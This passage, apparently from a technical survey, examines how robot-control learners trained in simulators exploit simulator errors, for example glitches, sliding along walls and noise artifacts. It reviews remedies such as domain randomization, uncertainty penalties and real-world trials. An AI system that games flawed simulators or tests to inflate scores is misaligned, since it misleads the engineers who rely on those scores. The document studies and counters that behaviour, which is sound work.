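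The result is therefore weaker evidence against fidelity than it seems. The detailed simulators modeled more physics, but some of it did not match the real Spot robot. When the researchers measured how inaccurately Spot followed its commands and added that error to the simple simulator, the robot's routes became about 5 percentage points more efficient. The researchers limit their claim to tasks like navigation, where a separate controller moves the legs, and write that learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers still needs accurate physics.

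In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) describe a task in which a Baxter robot held a tool loosely in its gripper and had to swing it to a chosen angle by moving its arm and adjusting its grip. Policies trained in V-REP, a general simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely and sometimes dropped the tool. The researchers then wrote a small simulator with little more than the equations of a two-part arm and a simple friction model, and randomly varied the friction and the delay before the robot responded to a command. Policies trained in this simulator succeeded in about 93% of trials with one tool and 83% with another that was not used in training.

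The small simulator was cruder than V-REP in most ways, but it more closely matched how Baxter responds to commands, which V-REP had oversimplified. A general measure of fidelity would probably have favored V-REP, because it would have counted many features that did not matter for this task.

Realism can also make learning harder. *Too Much of a Good Thing* gives the example of a heavy humanoid, whose joints must be stiff to hold it up. Doubling all of a robot's dimensions raises the required stiffness about 16-fold but the available motor torque only eightfold. A learner's first random movements then quickly hit the motors' limits and teach it little. The paper proposes training a policy in an easy simulator without delays, joint friction or torque limits, then having a second policy imitate the resulting motion in an accurate simulator before it goes onto the robot. This position paper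 reports only one case, the humanoid Apollo, and gives no success rates. Its method still needs an accurate simulator for the final stage of training.

### The high correlations of 2026

Despite these failures, simulated and real results agreed very well in several recent evaluations. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) and *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in a physics simulator from videos or panoramic images. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a learned simulator that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results with existing real ones, and *X2Real* (2026) evaluated one policy across many tasks. All six concern robot arms handling objects.

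| Evaluation | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Five types of policy on seven tasks | 0.91 on average |
| Lu and colleagues | Four types of policy on three tasks | 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects, with 752 real trials | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | One policy on general tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | The same policy with precision tasks included | 0.74 |
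| Sato and colleagues | Three types of policy on two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Eight policies | 0.99 |

These correlations are impressive, but a correlation can be high for reasons that have little to do with the simulator's accuracy. With only three policies, it would exceed 0.98 about 6% of the time even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated. It also depends on how much the policies differ, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when their real success rates are similar.

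A high correlation also doesn't show whether simulated scores are too high or too low. In most of Sato and colleagues' comparisons, success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than in reality. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation. Of the paired trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away. Simulated success is not always an upper limit on real success, although *SO-101 Bench* recommends reading it that way. The policy in *X2Real* put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and never in simulation.

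Still, a simulator that ranks policies correctly is useful, and the agreement in these evaluations is too widespread to be an accident. Where the policies were trained matters more. Sato and colleagues trained theirs on demonstrations people gave by steering the real robot. Ranawaka and colleagues used existing general-purpose policies and others they fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. The policy in *X2Real* was trained without simulated data, and Jeon and colleagues scored existing policies that had not been trained in their simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations for another learned simulator, again with policies trained on real data. In all these cases, the simulator had no part in producing the policies it scored.

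### Scoring a policy and optimizing one

A policy trained outside the simulator encounters the simulator's errors only by chance. The correlation between simulated and real performance therefore reflects the errors in the states such policies visit, and adding a single policy that visits other states can change it completely.

Suppose five policies with real success rates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% score 15, 25, 55, 65 and 95% in a simulator. The correlation between real and simulated success is 0.985. A learner then trains in the same simulator and finds a glitch, so its policy scores 100% there but 10% in reality. Adding this sixth policy lowers the correlation to 0.41, although the simulator hasn't changed. An engineer who relied on the first correlation and picked the policy with the highest simulator score would choose the sixth, which ties for the lowest real success rate.

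Choosing among finished policies is also a search, but a very small one. When eight policies are equally good, the optimizer's curse makes the highest score too high by an expected 1.4 or so standard deviations, compared with 4.9 for a million policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* recommends choosing promising policies by their simulated scores, without real trials. That seems reasonable for a handful of policies that learned from real data, but the same evidence would not justify training a policy to maximize those scores.

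*H2RBench* (2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results, but the two sets of results come from different policies. It scores policies trained on simulated robot data only in simulation, and compares them with policies trained on real robot data and scored on the physical robot. This tests whether the simulator ranks training methods correctly, but it does not measure G for any one policy.

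Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned an existing policy on demonstrations generated in their simulator and tested it in simulation and on a real robot before and after the training. On the tasks it practiced, simulated success rose from 30% to 61% and real success from 28% to 46%. The training helped, but the gap between simulated and real success grew from 2 percentage points to 15. Another policy, which started from a more general version of the same model, reached 51% in simulation and 45% in reality. The first policy led the second by 10 points in simulation but by only 1 point on the real robot.

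On seven tasks outside its training, the first policy's gap shrank from 11 points to 7. This is what we would expect if the policy had adapted to the simulator only where it practiced, though differences of a few points could also be chance. The policy was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so it copied demonstrations instead of trying actions to see which scored best. That gives simulator errors less opportunity to affect the result.

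Policies that learn by imitation in simulation can transfer well to the real world. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on 1,000 simulated demonstrations put a block into a bowl in 14 of 15 real trials, while one trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 13. Their program had discarded about two thirds of the simulated attempts, including any with implausible motion such as joints turning too fast, whereas a reinforcement learner does not discard such motion if it earns reward.

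The main exception among these correlations comes from Kadian and colleagues, whose nine models were all trained by reinforcement learning in some version of the simulator that scored them. The correlation between simulated and real scores was low when the simulator allowed sliding and high when it did not. This suggests that simulated scores can predict real ones even for optimized policies, once engineers remove the errors those policies exploit. But the researchers found the sliding problem only by investigating why simulated and real results matched poorly, and they did not train new models to check for other exploitable errors.

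A simulator used as a test can also become a target for optimization. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, describes systems that run a program in simulation, inspect the failure, revise the code and try again. In one of them, better feedback and a library of earlier solutions raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%, and an evolutionary search added another 10 percentage points. Li and colleagues write that researchers rarely measure whether each pass in simulation carries over to the real robot, and they call for checks "reliable enough to trust under search".

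Researchers could test this by taking an existing simulator with a correlation above 0.9 between simulated and real success, training policies in it by reinforcement learning, and testing them on the real robot at regular intervals during training. If real success kept rising with simulated success, that would suggest large gaps are less common in practice than the theorems allow. If simulated success kept rising late in training but real success did not, the high correlation would have held only for policies not yet trained enough to exploit the simulator's errors.

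## Training and testing methods that reduce exploitation

Kadian and colleagues only had to change one setting once they knew that learners gained from sliding along walls. Engineers usually don't know in advance which errors a learner will find, so they also need methods that work on unnoticed errors. The oldest is to randomize parts of the simulator, so that behavior tuned to its exact details no longer earns a high score.

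### Noise as a remedy and as a new error

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how noise in a simulator affects how well simulated behavior carries over to a real robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimeters across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot and evolved neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or drive toward a lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had no random noise, the same amount as the real ones, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, then put the networks on the real robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

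| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Same as the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores averaged over five networks, so the failures are more informative. One network trained without noise learned to turn exactly 90 degrees each time and circle the arena forever. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it wandered off this circuit and hit objects on its blind side.

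Too much noise in the simulator was itself an error, and evolution exploited it. When the robot faced the lamp, both its light sensors read just below the level that made the network drive forward. In the simulator, the extra noise kept pushing the readings over that level, so the robot advanced. The real robot's sensors were less noisy, and the same network made it jitter from side to side and sometimes back into the rear wall.

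### Varying what the simulator gets wrong

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that noise must vary between trials as well as within them, because a controller can otherwise rely on the noise being there every time. In his method, the engineer chooses the few real-world features that the task requires and models them roughly. Everything else in the simulator is filler, which the engineer changes at random between trials. The engineer also varies the modeled features slightly so that the controller learns to tolerate small errors in them.

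Jakobi tested this method on a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the corridor, and the Khepera robot had to remember which side and turn that way at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, had no junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. The simulated robot then had a solid wall behind it, where a real one would have had the opening it came through.

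Jakobi therefore varied the sensor readings from that part of the wall, setting them to their maximum in some trials and to low or random values in others. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, so one that relied on those readings would do badly in some trials and score lower than one that ignored them. He also varied the width and length of the corridors and the response of the wheels.

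Evolution took about four hours and covered the equivalent of 17 months of driving. The real robot then completed the task in all 60 trials. In 20 of these the corridor was 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in training.

Engineers now call this approach domain randomization, and the randomly drawn simulators of Muratore and colleagues are an example. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) combines both kinds of variation for a humanoid robot by keeping some sensor errors fixed for an episode and changing others at every step.

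*GzDRL* (2026) varied a drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% while the drone learned to balance a pole. Over 1,000 test episodes with these properties randomized, the resulting policy averaged 643 points, against 440 for a policy trained with fixed properties. The test used the same simulator and varied the same properties, so it did not measure how either policy handles errors in the simulator's equations.

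Tests on real robots are more relevant. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that randomization improved real-world success for robot arms, most of all when researchers varied the table height and camera position. Changing the scene at every frame worked better than changing it once per episode. This seems to contradict Jakobi, but the two results may be compatible because a robot arm should ignore the background in every frame, while Jakobi worried about noise that a controller could use to drive its wheels.

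Randomizing across very different conditions may also make a policy move too cautiously in all of them, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Da and colleagues warn that heavy randomization can make training break down, and describe an automatic version that starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) recommends fitting the ranges to recordings of the real system. Without such recordings, the known upper bound on the sim-to-real gap grows faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators.

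### Why a shared error survives

Jakobi's method works only if the random versions of an unreliable feature have nothing in common. He admitted that this is hard to ensure, and engineers usually don't try to when they randomize a simulator. They vary its numbers, such as masses and friction coefficients, but leave the program that uses them unchanged.

The weight on a spring that bounced ten times a second gained 39% in energy per step under Euler's method. If an engineer varies its mass by up to 10% either way, it bounces slightly faster or slower, and the gain ranges from 36% to 44%. Every version still gains energy from the simulator's error, so a learner can rely on that error.

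A learner can exploit an error that isn't present in every version of the simulator. Suppose an honest policy earns 60 points in every version, while a policy that uses a glitch earns 100 where the glitch works and 20 where it fails. The glitch policy has the higher average if the glitch works in more than half the versions. If it earns 10,000 points where the glitch works, the glitch needs to work in only about 0.4% of them. Scoring each policy by its lowest score in any version would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with an error that all the versions share.

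A policy with memory could do better still by trying the glitch at the start of each episode and continuing only if it worked. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a memoryless policy to control a fusion device and caution that one with memory might fit the simulator's behavior too closely.

The clearest failures of randomization on real machines concern safety. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot, with a limit on a measure of unsafe behavior. With randomization alone, the policies stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, because the average over the simulated versions had underestimated the unsafe behavior. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect randomization to fail whenever no setting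 of the simulator matches the real system.

### Better models of the parts that matter

Another approach is to find the part of the simulator that causes the most trouble and model it more accurately. For legged robots, this is often the motors. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo and colleagues found that an ideal motor model, which assumes the motor delivers any torque instantly, was wrong by 3.55 newton-meters on average. They then recorded the robot moving its feet at 1 to 25 cycles per second while they pushed it by hand, and used the data to train a neural network that predicted the torque with an average error of 0.74 newton-meters.

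The range of speeds in those recordings may matter as much as the accuracy. If a learner tried a rapid jitter like the Open Ant's, its movements would still be within the recorded range, and the network would probably predict how little the motors can do at that speed.

*KlaskTron* (2026), a paper on a physical platform where learning machines compete, directly compares a learned motor model with randomization. The researchers recorded 12.5 minutes of movement and trained a small network to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps, which was enough to learn the motors' delay and limits. Policies trained with this model and no randomization worked on the real machine, while policies trained with ideal motors and randomization did not.

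*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to build the motor model. A separate learner corrects the simulated torques and is rewarded when the simulated joints move as the real ones did. This uses an optimizer to reduce simulator error, but its corrections might also compensate for some other fault, such as the wrong friction, and then be misleading when a policy moves the robot differently.

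*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) notes that learned motor models are spreading only slowly beyond four-legged robots, to machines including an excavator and a mechanical finger. Learned motor models also leave the rest of the simulator unchanged, so even a perfect one would not have stopped Habitat's robots from sliding along walls. The network in *KlaskTron* also has no data on commands above 0.7 meters per second.

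### Penalizing uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 discourage a learner from entering situations that a learned simulator's recordings don't cover. Both estimate the uncertainty with several networks, as the penalty in Singh's audit did. MOPO subtracts a penalty at each step:

new reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where the engineer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. MOReL ends the episode with a fixed penalty once the networks disagree by more than a set amount, much as Kearns and Singh's algorithm treats unknown states.

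Suppose normal walking earns 1 point per step with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a glitch earns 5 with an uncertainty of 0.9. If λ is 6, subtracting λ times the uncertainty leaves 0.4 points for walking and −0.4 for the glitch, so the learner walks. But if the networks are wrong about the glitch and still give it an uncertainty of only 0.1, the glitch stays 4 points ahead whatever λ is. If the glitch's uncertainty stays at 0.9 but walking's rises to 0.2, walking is worth −0.2 points per step, and the learner does better by ending the episode at once, as one of Singh's policies did.

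As and colleagues apply the same idea to physics simulators. At each training step, several randomized copies of the simulator predict the next state from the same state and action, and the spread of their predictions adds to the safety cost. In simulated tests with eight or more copies, policies stayed within the limit, and training took only slightly longer.

They also stayed within it on both real robots, in five trials per policy on the car and ten on the four-legged robot. The car earned more reward than with randomization alone because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting its target. As and colleagues prove that the method is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the simulator's errors could do. That condition fails for a fault in code that all the copies share, because the copies would agree exactly and the penalty would be zero.

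*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* shows how overconfident such networks can be. After 100 steps, greater disagreement among the released simulator's five predictions usually meant a larger error, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. The disagreement was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100, so no single λ can be right for both.

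The five predictors are overconfident partly because they share 89% of their parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated, but Singh still found them far too confident.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

When engineers already know where a simulator is unreliable, they don't need to infer it from disagreement. Degrave and colleagues trained a learner in a simulator of a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The simulator was generally accurate but was known to represent some conditions poorly. Whenever the plasma entered those conditions, they ended the episode and gave the learner a large negative reward.

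The researchers handled a fault in the real power supplies similarly. The supplies could stick at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so training discouraged currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage so that the current passed through zero quickly.

The finished policy controlled 19 coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second, without further training. In the basic test, its average error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimeters, below the target of 2 centimeters. Stopping alone doesn't explain this result, because the researchers also modeled delays in the equipment and varied the plasma's properties between episodes. Still, this is the closest precedent for an automatic version of the instructor's envelope display.

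A simulator approved for upset training already compares the airplane's angles with the validation envelope and shows the instructor the result. A training program could make the same comparison at every time step and end the episode when the airplane leaves the envelope. It could also apply a penalty where the data come only from wind tunnels. Either rule would have to cover how fast the controls move, which the usual chart leaves out.

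An instructor may tolerate a brief excursion outside the range where the model is known to be accurate, but an automatic rule probably should not. If the rule allowed up to one second outside at a time, a learner could repeatedly spend 0.9 seconds outside and 0.1 seconds inside, flying 90% of the episode outside that range.

Stopping does nothing about errors inside the boundary, and someone has to draw the boundary correctly. Learned simulators don't come with such a chart. In the audit of the legged robot's simulator, a check for physically inconsistent predictions was no better than chance at flagging bad steps during a run. Singh also found that resetting the simulator to the true state whenever the networks disagreed strongly helped less than resetting it on a fixed schedule.

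### Going back to the real machine

All these methods rely on what the engineers knew before training. Real trials of the trained policy provide information about the states it actually reaches, which is why Ross and Bagnell's guarantee depends on collecting new data after each round.

Jakobi and colleagues describe an older experiment by Nolfi and others in which controllers evolved in simulation transferred badly to a real Khepera robot. The controllers worked after a few more generations of evolution on the robot itself.

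*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* describes a more recent case from the same Swiss tokamak. The researchers used reinforcement learning to plan how to shut down the plasma safely. After a few trial runs, five shutdowns in a row succeeded. They then raised the plasma current by 20%, to a level for which they had no shutdown data, and both attempts succeeded. The researchers urge caution because these numbers are small.

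Developers can also train a learner directly on real data alongside simulated data. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study in which this combination improved robots' real-world performance by 38% on average over real data alone. Adding new data to a simulator is less certain to help, as Singh found with the fine-tuned copies.

Each round of simulator correction fixes only the errors that the latest policy encountered. The next policy may find others, so engineers have to repeat the process until simulated and real returns agree for the policy they intend to use.

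Wagenmaker and colleagues use the simulator to train policies that explore, and the final policy then learns the task from real data, so the simulated score no longer matters. They reason that exploring takes less precision than succeeding. A robot arm has to push a puck accurately to complete the task, but almost any contact with the puck shows how it slides. A simulator error can still send the exploring policies to useless places, which wastes time, but it can't add false reward to the final policy's score. The method requires a period of experimentation on the real machine, which is reasonable for a robot pushing a puck but much less so for an airliner.

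### Searching for errors on purpose

Because optimizers are good at finding simulator errors, engineers can use one to look for errors before training begins. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers who studied the cartwheeling cheetah, proposes something close to this in Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*. In his example, a robot moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt. A second learner chooses the objects and the belt's speed, and earns reward when the robot fails. He mentions related work on self-driving cars, called adaptive stress testing. The post is an opinion piece without results, but Lambert says a couple of companies told him they were already doing this.

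Lambert's learner searches for weaknesses in the robot's controller, so it would need a different reward to search for simulator errors. Dann and colleagues suggest rewarding the size of the error, which works only where engineers know the right answer. Elsewhere, engineers could reward violations of a physical law, such as energy appearing from nowhere. Such a search would probably have found the error in Euler's method quickly, because the energy the method wrongly adds increases steadily with the speed of the motion, and a hill-climbing algorithm could follow that increase.

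Engineers could also run the same actions in two simulators and reward any difference between the results. This would expose a fault in one simulator, but not a shortcut that both use. An energy check also misses some faults, and it might well have missed the robots that slid along walls.

A search that finds no simulator errors may have missed some. The cautious tuning program never found the cheetah's cartwheel, although the bug was there. One way to test a search is to plant known errors in the simulator, as Efroni planted loopholes in computing tasks, and count how many the search finds. If it misses half of them, it has probably missed real errors too.

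### Trials of the finished policy

The most direct test is to run the finished policy in reality many times and count the failures. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, and the amount is easy to calculate. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

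highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The exact figures for some of the perfect records described above, and for two longer ones, are:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (tokamak shutdowns) | 45% |
| 6 (puck pushing) | 39% |
| 60 (Jakobi's maze) | 4.9% |
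| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run of 300 trials without a failure puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and engineers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million trials would take three million trials without a failure, so real trials can't replace the other methods where failures are very serious.

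The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred walks on a dry floor cannot be used to bound the failure rate on a wet floor. Retraining also produces a new policy, so the count of trials restarts at zero.

Choosing among policies also weakens the test result. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the final test too, and the remedy is to run a fresh set of trials on any policy that passes.

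### What a standard for learners would add

None of these researchers proposes a fidelity standard for optimizing learners. The additions below are inferred from their results and from the weaknesses of the pilot standards.

| Question | Answer in Part 60, for pilots | Addition for learners |
|---|---|---|
| Where should engineers test the simulator? | In listed maneuvers | In the states that the finished policy visits |
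| When should they repeat the tests? | Every year | After every retraining |
| What happens at the edge of the envelope? | The instructor sees a display and decides | The episode ends automatically |
| Who looks for unknown errors? | Pilots who fly the simulator as they would the aircraft | An optimizer that gains reward from errors |

Engineers would run the policy in the simulator to see which states it visits, then start with those where it spends the most time or earns the most reward. The standard would have to place states too dangerous to test in an aircraft outside the automatic limit and require engineers to retrain the policy without them.

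Running full tests after every retraining would take a lot of work, especially if engineers retrain every week. To reduce it, they could compare the states the new policy visits with those already tested, and run new simulator tests only where the coverage ratio exceeds a set figure. They would still have to restart the real-world trials, because those measure the policy rather than the simulator.

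The search for errors would need to try at least as many controllers as the training run does. If one controller in a million triggers a glitch, a random search of 100,000 controllers has only about a 10% chance of finding it, while a training run that tries ten million would almost certainly find it.
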